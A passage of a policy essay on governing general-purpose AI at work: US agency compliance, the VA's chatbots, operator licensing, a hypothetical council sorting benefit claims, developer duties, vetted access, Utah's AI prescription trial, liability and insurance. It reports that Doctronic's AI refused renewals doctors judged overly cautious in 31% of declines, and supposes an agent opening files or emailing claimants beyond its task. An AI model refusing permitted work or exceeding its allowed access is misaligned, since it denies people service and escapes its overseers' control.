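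The memorandum requires the impact assessment to include plans for reassessing the system after a "significant modification". The definition includes a change of context, scope or purpose that would make earlier training misleading, so the requirement is close to the review step described above. However, small pilots are exempt, officials can waive requirements, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems.

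Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI concerned. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Energy relabelled two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory as not high-impact, which exempted them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update.

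Some agencies therefore changed what they did in response to the deadline, while others changed only the labels. None of these reports shows whether trained operators made fewer mistakes. Some relabelling may have been correct, since an assistant that tidies up emails isn't a principal basis for any important decision. But an agency can quickly start relying on the same assistant for such decisions.

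Critics also think the "principal basis" test excludes too many uses from the high-impact category. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses and classed 12% as high-impact. Agencies decided that another 110 were not high-impact, although they belonged to categories the memorandum presumes to be. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls the test "extremely narrow". The computer scientist Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the previous administration's policy, says it would be much easier to judge whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all.

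In August 2026 the US Office of Personnel Management advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about tools that rank applicants. Friedler's test is the better trigger for training. It would catch many minor uses, but a short lesson costs far less than a full impact assessment, so a rule-maker could set a low threshold for training and a higher one for impact assessments.

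Task drift has happened at the VA, which gave staff two general chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat. Clinicians used them for patient documentation, but the department didn't class them as high-impact, according to Nextgov's *VA’s AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026). It also didn't centrally evaluate the prompts, or the answers that might influence clinical decisions. The department's inspector general examined the chatbots between October 2025 and February 2026, before the compliance deadline, and published the findings in June in *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). FedScoop reported that a separate pilot of an AI scribe, which only drafts clinical notes, seemed to have more governance.

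The VA had experience with this kind of record-keeping. Government Executive (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses across the government, and the VA reported 215 of them, more than any other agency. The VA still missed an important use of a product not designed for clinical work.

### Licensing the organisation

A regulator could instead examine whether an organisation can find and manage its own uses. Britain is preparing to license companies this way to run driverless vehicles. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, one company is responsible for how an automated vehicle drives. On journeys where nobody aboard is in charge, a licensed operator must also detect and deal with problems, such as a car that stops on a level crossing. The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and able to do the job competently. Passengers need no training. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would similarly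 shift responsibility for drones to companies.

The Act became law in May 2024, but operator licensing depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027, and to allow small passenger pilots under a separate permit scheme from spring 2026.

A licensing authority can inspect an operator's finances, procedures and record of handling faults. It can't see whether the person monitoring the cars is paying attention, at least until something goes wrong. It also knows what the operator does, because the vehicles carry people or goods by road and each authorisation specifies the places and conditions in which they may drive themselves. An authority that licensed an organisation to use a general assistant could judge how well the organisation finds and checks new tasks, but would have much less basis for judging its competence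 at the tasks themselves.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, takes a similar approach without a regulator. It describes how an organisation should manage AI, and outside auditors can certify that the organisation follows it. The organisation must work out what competence people need if their work affects its AI, make sure they have it and keep evidence of this. It must also assess the impact of its AI systems, and reassess it when it plans significant changes. Interface cites the standard as a model for recording competence.

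Auditors read documents, interview staff and look at samples of work, so they can find out that staff aren't following a record, but they are unlikely to notice a task that was never recorded. The organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, and a buyer may not realise that it leaves out, say, the personnel department. One of the standard's controls requires the organisation to keep to an AI system's intended uses. With a general chatbot, the organisation has to write those down itself, and task records would be a sensible way to do it.

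### Finding the uses nobody recorded

Inspectors and auditors both depend on the organisation learning about uses it didn't plan. An earlier memorandum from VA OIG (2026) reported that the people introducing the chatbots at the VA had not coordinated with its patient safety centre, and that the department's health service had no formal way to identify, track or resolve the risks of generative AI.

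Aviation has had a system for collecting this sort of news since 1976. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA. The FAA responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, and arranged for NASA to run it so that pilots wouldn't have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reports it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

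An employer could offer its staff similar terms. Someone who had used a chatbot for a new kind of task, or had caught a mistake just in time, could report it without fear of punishment, even if they had used a personal account. Each report could lead to a new task record. The AI Act's reporting duty is much narrower, because it covers only high-risk systems. Deployers of these systems must report serious incidents. They must also warn the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor if they have reason to think a system may present a risk even when used as instructed. If a nurse notices a wrong dose in a general chatbot's summary of a patient's notes and corrects it, the hospital probably has nothing to report under the Act, but it badly needs to know that nurses are using the chatbot for this.

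People can report only what they notice. The United crew knew how close they had come to the ground, but a clerk who believes a false summary will not report it. The number of reports is also a poor measure of safety, because it may rise when people make more mistakes or when they trust the reporting system more. An employer therefore needs to check samples of work as well.

### A council starts sorting claims

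Suppose a town council in an EU country buys a general-purpose AI assistant, and in January 2028 its clerks begin using it to draft letters asking benefit claimants for missing documents. By March there is a backlog. A clerk pastes in some claims and asks the assistant which ones lack payslips, which is still a clerical job. A week later the clerk asks it which claimants look eligible for help with their rent, so that officers can handle those first.

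The council's list of restricted requests includes judging whether someone qualifies for a benefit, so the clerk stops and tells a manager. The table shows the record for the letters, the record the council would need before sorting any claims, and the changes that trigger new training.

| | Before: drafting letters | After: sorting claims | Triggers new training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task** | Ask claimants for missing documents | Sort claims into "likely eligible", "unclear" and "likely ineligible" | **Yes**, staff must know the benefit rules |
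| **Possible harm** | A confusing letter and a short delay | Weeks without rent money, or a wrongful refusal | **Yes**, the task is now consequential |
| **Likely error** | Wrong date or document | Overlooked evidence, or an unusual household misread | **Yes**, staff must learn to spot it |
| **Access** | Only what the clerk pastes in | The claims database | **Yes**, staff must learn what it may open |
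| **Who may do it** | Any clerk | A trained benefits officer | No, this follows from the task |
| **Check** | Compare the letter with the file | Decide every claim from the file, and recheck 40 "likely ineligible" claims a month without seeing the label | **Yes**, officers must practise it |
| **Next review** | In a year, or after a change | In three months, or after a change or complaint | No |

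A benefits officer already knows the eligibility rules, so the new training might take only a morning. It would cover the assistant's typical mistakes and how to decide a claim without being swayed by the label the assistant gives it. A clerk would need months of training in benefits work, so the council takes the task away from the clerk.

Evaluating eligibility for essential public benefits is on the Act's high-risk list, so the council also needs an Article 27 assessment. If the vendor has clearly excluded this use, the council could become the provider, as the furniture maker did, and should probably drop the plan. FRA warns that preparatory work, such as selecting or categorising information, can still influence the outcome. This weakens the argument the council might make that sorting only prepares for an officer's decision. Here the label would determine who waits longest, even if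 officers eventually got every claim right.

### Would it work in practice?

This fails most easily if the council just copies its record from a template and files it. Interface gave a similar warning about certificates. One remedy is to require the record to include a check that produces results, so that an inspector can ask for the 40 rechecked claims and find out what the council did about the errors. If a month's pile of 200 "likely ineligible" claims contains 10 that are eligible, a random check of 40 has about a 90% chance of including at least one. If it contains only two, the chance falls to 36%. The check is good at revealing a bad sorting method but is likely to miss an individual eligible claimant, so an officer still has to decide every claim.

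Small organisations have fewer people to keep records but also fewer tasks to record. The furniture maker might need half a dozen short entries, and a trade association could supply drafts for common jobs such as answering complaints. Missing expertise is harder to supply. If no one at the firm can judge whether a contract clause is sound, the entry should refer staff to a lawyer. Larger bodies also struggle with classification. The US Small Business Administration identified no high-impact uses in its inventory, and in September 2026 its inspector general called for it to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

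Drift is harder to deal with, because the council's clerk could easily have carried on. Managers can review a sample of requests each month, and software can flag words such as "eligible" or "rank", though staff should know they are being monitored. If the VA had done either with its chatbots, it would probably have found the clinical notes quickly. Neither method covers personal accounts, so employers have to rely on staff being willing to report what they do there.

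Agents cause a different problem. If the council asks an agent to "help clear the backlog", it might open tax files, email claimants or write its own program to score them, and the council could not have predicted those steps when it recorded the task. The council can still record what the agent is allowed to affect. It could allow the agent to read claims but not to send messages, change records or open other databases, and enforce this through the agent's account permissions. An officer would then need to know how to read the agent's log and when to withdraw its access.

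Permissions don't control what an agent does with the data it is allowed to see. An agent with access only to claims could still sort them by nationality, and an officer reading a long log might miss it. To catch this, the council would need someone who knows how to compare the results for different groups of claimants.

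## What can be done through developers, access and liability?

Keeping task records, sampling requests and reading an agent's logs take time, and a furniture maker with 40 staff has little to spare. Others can do part of the work. Developers can make a model safer before anyone uses it, or let only vetted people use its most dangerous abilities. A licensing body can examine the AI itself. Courts can make whoever is responsible for harm pay for it, which gives insurers a reason to ask how a firm uses AI.

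### Judging a model by what it can do

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply however a model is used. Since August 2025, a company that puts a new model on the EU market has had to document it and explain its abilities and limits to businesses that build on it. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, whose advanced abilities could cause serious harm on a large scale, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

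Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Developers who follow that chapter must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people; and humans losing control of the model.

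To assess the risk from biological weapons, for example, a developer can start from the harm and work out what a would-be attacker lacks. If the attacker lacks practical laboratory skill, the developer can test whether the model provides it. It could give a set of laboratory problems to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare how far they get. The developer decides in advance what level of ability would be unacceptable without extra safeguards. It leaves a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users may later get more out of the model with better tools. It then reports its findings to the Commission's AI Office.

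The developer needs a list of harms, but it never needs to know what ordinary customers will do with the model. A list of harms is much shorter than a list of uses and changes more slowly. OpenAI reasoned this way when it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, because the rating reflects what the model can do, not what customers had asked of it.

Developers' duties to carry out this kind of assessment are worth having because only they can deal with dangers such as a model helping someone make a pathogen. An employer has no way to test its chatbot for that ability, and training staff would not reduce the danger. The assessment does little to prevent everyday mistakes, which are left to others. A badly drafted contract clause, for example, is not a systemic risk, however much it costs the supplier. Tests for dangerous abilities also look for the best a model can do, while most accidents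 at work come from its worst answers.

### Products for people with no training

Developers can also build protection into the product. Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. Fable 5 passed questions about certain areas of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier, less capable model, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. This safeguard works the same way regardless of the user's expertise.

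That sameness is also the main drawback of the rerouting, because a biologist with a good reason to ask gets the weaker model, however well trained they are. Researchers complained as soon as they learned of it. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, published in August 2026, confirmed that Fable models would continue to block professional questions about biology and drug development. The company was setting up a separate programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos models.

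Similar design could prevent accidents. A chatbot could show a warning when someone asks it to rank job applicants, which would have reached the furniture maker's office workers when they needed it. An agent could ask for confirmation before it deletes a file or sends a payment. A developer could also build in a signal like the traffic light that helped the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study, and update it with every new version of the model.

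Warnings have to be rare, though, or people will learn to click past them. Someone also has to anticipate a use before writing a warning for it, but the high-risk uses in Annex III of the AI Act would be a sensible place to start.

### Who gets access to the dangerous abilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI both give vetted customers access to model capabilities that they withhold from the public. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, revised in October 2026, has three levels of access for security work. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a similar arrangement from the time of GPT-5.5. OpenAI also has two programmes for biology, one for its main models (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*) and one for its specialist life sciences models (*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*).

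| Programme | Who can apply | Identity | Purpose | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID, plus business details for organisations | Description of the security work | None required |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | As above | Authorised attacks on systems to find their weaknesses | Certificates, accreditation or past work |
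| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | As above | Authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids | Individual review with the US government |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | Organisations and individuals | Identity and trust checks | Planned defensive work | OpenAI may ask about the organisation's capabilities |
| OpenAI, biology research | Organisations | Identity and affiliation | Research that fits the institution's mission | None listed |
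| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Organisations and US university labs | Check on the organisation | Planned research | None listed |

Every programme checks who the applicant is and asks what they want to do. Only some ask for evidence of skill, and none tests how well people use the model. A penetration-testing certificate shows that its holder can break into computer systems, but not that they can tell when Claude is wrong. Anthropic probably values the certificate because it helps distinguish a real tester from someone posing as one. An in-house team can offer conference talks or an old test report instead, which would be odd if Anthropic mainly wanted to measure competence.

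Nobody can check motive directly, so the companies rely on indirect signs and on being able to trace people. Anthropic requires organisations at the upper two levels to confirm that they carry out background checks, and it generally keeps data from everyone in the programme to look for misuse. OpenAI asks biology customers about their controls on insiders and wants a named person to oversee access. These customers must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and cover OpenAI's costs if someone sues over use that breaks the terms. For its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI also considers biosafety and security controls. Much of this resembles organisational authorisation, with a private company in place of the regulator.

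A determined person with a real job at a real laboratory could still pass such checks. OpenAI expects its checks, combined with its other safeguards, to reduce the risk of misuse substantially but not to prevent all of it, according to the Japanese version of its application form, *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*.

Downloadable models limit what vetting can achieve even more, because nobody vets the people who run them. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. Those scores measure general ability, so the delay for any one dangerous skill could be longer or shorter. Some models offered only to vetted users are also stronger than any on general sale, and measuring against those would lengthen the delay. Still,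 a company that restricts a model today should expect a comparable one to become freely available fairly soon.

Even a three-month delay is useful in cybersecurity, because defenders who get quick access to the restricted model can use it to find and repair flaws before attackers have the same help. Anthropic aims to decide Defense Access applications within two days and Red Team applications within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the Red Team decisions. The delay is less useful in biology, because society can't develop and distribute a vaccine for an unknown pathogen in three months, whereas a company can repair software in days. Vetted access in biology will stay effective for long only if the developers of downloadable models also keep the most dangerous abilities out of them.

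Small security firms can qualify for Red Team Access without an industry accreditation, but they need more documents. Such a firm must have been registered for at least a year, describe its services publicly, employ at least two certified testers and provide a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements seem reasonable for firms that want help testing the security of power companies, but they would be excessive for an employer who wants help writing letters, a kind of use that none of these programmes tries to cover.

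### Examining the AI like a doctor

The prescription rule for medical devices relies on a licensed human to judge the product. Some doctors and lawyers have proposed licensing the product as well. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that the FDA's device rules suit narrow tools but struggle with generative models that work across many areas of medicine. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes their alternative. An AI system would pass a version of the national board exams and then work under supervision at an accredited health system, as new doctors do in residency. It would receive a licence for particular functions, patients and degrees of independence. A board would retest it every year, hear complaints, and suspend or revoke the licence if necessary.

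Liability for mistakes would depend on how independently the AI works. The clinician and the hospital would be liable when a clinician supervises it closely, and the developer would be liable when it works largely alone on lower-risk jobs.

Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel made a similar proposal in *JAMA* in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes an AI system for a rural clinic that has lost its doctors. The system would have to score at least as well as the median recent human candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam, and then treat a set number of patients while human clinicians reviewed the cases. Its licence would last a year or two and apply only to that setting. The licence might allow the AI to take medical histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician.

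Testing a general-purpose model poses the same problem as testing its users, since the questions have to cover particular subjects. A medical exam can cover only a small part of medicine because a person who answers well on kidneys and hearts has usually studied the lungs too. Models are less consistent, as Kelly and colleagues found with their easy questions. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general models on images of the retina and warns that the findings may not apply to other kinds of image or other areas of medicine.

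Both proposals deal with this by listing the uses after all. Trang (2025) explains in *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* that a developer would license its base model, but the authority would specify the model's scope of practice. Outside that scope, the model would have no licence. A licence to "take histories in this clinic" is clear because it names a task. An employer could learn almost nothing from a chatbot's licence to do office work about whether to trust it with a scan.

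Examining models has practical advantages over examining people. An examiner can give a model thousands of cases overnight, and the result applies to every copy of that version. But the examiner would need to repeat the exam whenever the model changed, and developers now release models far too often for yearly retests. In an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the idea a clever thought experiment and doubt that licensing boards could easily acquire the expertise. They also expect that a central regulator would still have to look for harms before anyone used the system on patients.

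### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has gone some way towards letting AI practise medicine. In January 2026 it made a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews prescriptions. The state agreed not to enforce certain licensing rules against the company, but did not give the AI a licence. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

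Doctronic's AI can renew only 191 common drugs that a human has already prescribed, for up to 90 days. It can't start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) bars the company from using the waiver for any service missing from its proposal. Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and either side can end the agreement at any time.

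In the trial's first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third, a random sample. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the other 28% of cases, and doctors considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious.

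Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended about two renewals that neither doctor supported on the information the AI had gathered, and held back about nine that a doctor would have allowed. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and the sample was small, so these figures could overstate the system's accuracy. Utah's AI office has since arranged an independent evaluation. In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the state's medical board, the office noted that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. If so, some of the disagreements reflect ordinary differences between doctors rather than mistakes by the AI.

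In the second phase, if two in every 100 renewals are still doubtful and doctors review only a tenth of cases, most of the doubtful renewals will go through without review. The harm from these renewals appears small so far. About three months into the trial, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and the company had rated the disagreements as minor to moderate risks at most, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. However, outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, and the office did not yet have robust evidence that the service benefited patients. There is little elsewhere to compare the trial with, since *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) identifies only one published prospective trial of an AI that prescribes on its own.

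Doctors have criticized the trial. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact and asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. The state continued the trial and set up a working group with the board. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

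Bressman wants to license AI but opposes the way Utah has done it. Bressman (2026) calls the trial a flawed playbook in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, and elsewhere asks states to set clear standards themselves instead of letting developers set the terms. Utah's agreement with Doctronic largely adopts the company's own proposal and safety protocol. Supporters could answer that no standard existed and that a trial with a doctor checking every case is a fairly safe way to learn what a standard should contain.

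Utah is permitting more uses of AI. It approved a second company, Legion Health, to renew prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs only, and by October the experiment involved four companies and two health systems (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). The state also waives its rules for some dental diagnoses and a youth therapy programme (Axios, 2026, *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions*). Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, warns in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that approving one use can quickly lead to a much larger role for AI than anyone planned.

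Utah at least has to approve each new use openly, whereas no one approves the new uses people find for a chatbot. But approving uses one by one takes a lot of work. Utah's AI office had about 40 further proposals to assess and asked the medical board for help. A licensing body that tried to cover every task people give to a general-purpose model would have to assess thousands. Some advocates also want to make it hard to narrow a use once it is approved. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what a medical AI may do.

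### Making someone pay

Among the alternatives to a competence rule, liability is the easiest to apply to a tool with no fixed purpose, because courts look only at the use that went wrong and don't need a list of uses. A judge can decide whether it was careless to rely on a chatbot for a particular scan without considering its use for contracts or code. However, liability applies only after someone has been hurt.

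The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. While a manufacturer controls a product's updates, it can be liable for defects caused by a later update or by its failure to supply a safety update. A court can presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

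The directive also requires a court deciding whether a product is defective to consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The recitals give the example of someone who loses concentration while operating a machine. An office worker who accepts a fluent answer too readily is arguably doing much the same. A warning can't by itself make a defective product safe, so a vendor could not rely entirely on a line under the chat box telling people to check the answers.

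Only some outsiders harmed by a chatbot's mistakes at work could claim compensation under these rules. The claimant whose scan the chatbot misread could seek compensation from the vendor for a resulting injury. Carelessness by the employer would not reduce the payment the vendor owed, though the vendor might recover some of the money from the employer. The supplier with the bad contract would get nothing under the directive, which compensates people, not companies, and doesn't cover purely financial loss. Customers would get nothing for errors in records that the firm used only for business. Job applicants whom a chatbot ranked unfairly would also have to rely on other laws.

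Even the scan claim could fail. The directive does not count information as a product, and in 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot vendor could argue that a wrong answer is also just information. The claimant could reply that the software produced the mistake, whereas the newspaper only published one. No court has settled this, but the claimant appears to have the better argument, particularly if the vendor encouraged people to rely on the answers.

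Free open-source software that someone supplies outside a commercial activity is exempt. A business that builds such a model into a product and sells the product becomes liable as its manufacturer, and may have no liable supplier to share the cost. Small firms that save money by using a downloadable model should take this risk into account.

Most claims against deployers will depend on negligence, for which a claimant must normally show that the deployer failed to take reasonable care. In Europe, national law still governs these claims because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. In an early case in 2024, a Canadian tribunal awarded about C$650 to a grieving Air Canada customer after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible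 for its own words.

A negligence rule gives an employer a reason to train people, check their work and keep task records, without prescribing how. It can also make professionals too cautious. According to MedTech Dive, legal scholars wrote in *JAMA* that the law protects doctors who follow standard practice. A doctor who departs from it on an AI's advice risks being sued if the patient suffers, even if the advice was better on average. Doctors may therefore use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do.

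Liability also doesn't help people who never learn that anyone used AI, including many of the outsiders an employer can harm. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Mello noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, and Utah has since listed clearer liability terms as one of its improvements to the trial. But Mello says the courts have not worked out who should pay when a medical AI makes a mistake, mostly because few people have brought such cases.

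### Will insurers cover it?

Insurance could lead to checks on how a firm uses AI before anyone sues. An insurer that expects to pay for mistakes has a reason to ask what the firm uses AI for, who reviews the output and what has gone wrong before. It could charge less to firms that keep task records and recheck a sample of their work. Small firms might take an insurer's questionnaire more seriously than Article 4 of the AI Act, because they have to fill in the questionnaire every year.

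Some insurers have chosen not to cover harm from generative AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude such harm from general liability policies. An insurer that adds the broadest of these doesn't have to work out how a customer uses a chatbot. But the customer may not notice the change when it renews, and would then have to pay any excluded claim itself. If a 40-person firm can't afford to, the injured person may not be paid.

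Specialist cover is beginning to fill the gap. Doctronic says it has the first malpractice policy for an AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Both types of cover are easiest to price for a product with a specific job, because the insurer can measure how often it fails. For a general assistant, an insurer would need to know how often each kind of use leads to a claim, which hardly anyone knows. Insurers will probably collect this information faster than regulators because they see the claims, but an insurer that excludes AI altogether won't learn much.

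Employers worried about ordinary mistakes have the most to gain from better product design and the pressure of liability. Vetted access mainly protects the public from people with bad intentions.

| | Accidents | Misuse | Consumers | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer duties and safer products** | Better models and timely warnings help, but the systemic-risk rules rarely reach everyday errors | Strong while the developer controls the model | Protected without any training | Little work, but no say in the design |
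| **Vetted access** | Almost no effect on everyday tasks | Delays it until downloadable models catch up | Can't use the most dangerous abilities | Unaffected unless they do security or biology work, when they need more paperwork |
| **Licensing the AI** | Good for the tasks examined, none for the rest | Little, since people can still try to trick a licensed system | Can use an approved service without training | Can buy an approved service, but may struggle to get their own approved |
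| **Liability and insurance** | Encourages care and compensates some victims | Weak against people who hide or can't pay | Covered in the EU for injury, but not for purely financial loss | One large claim could ruin them if their policy excludes AI |
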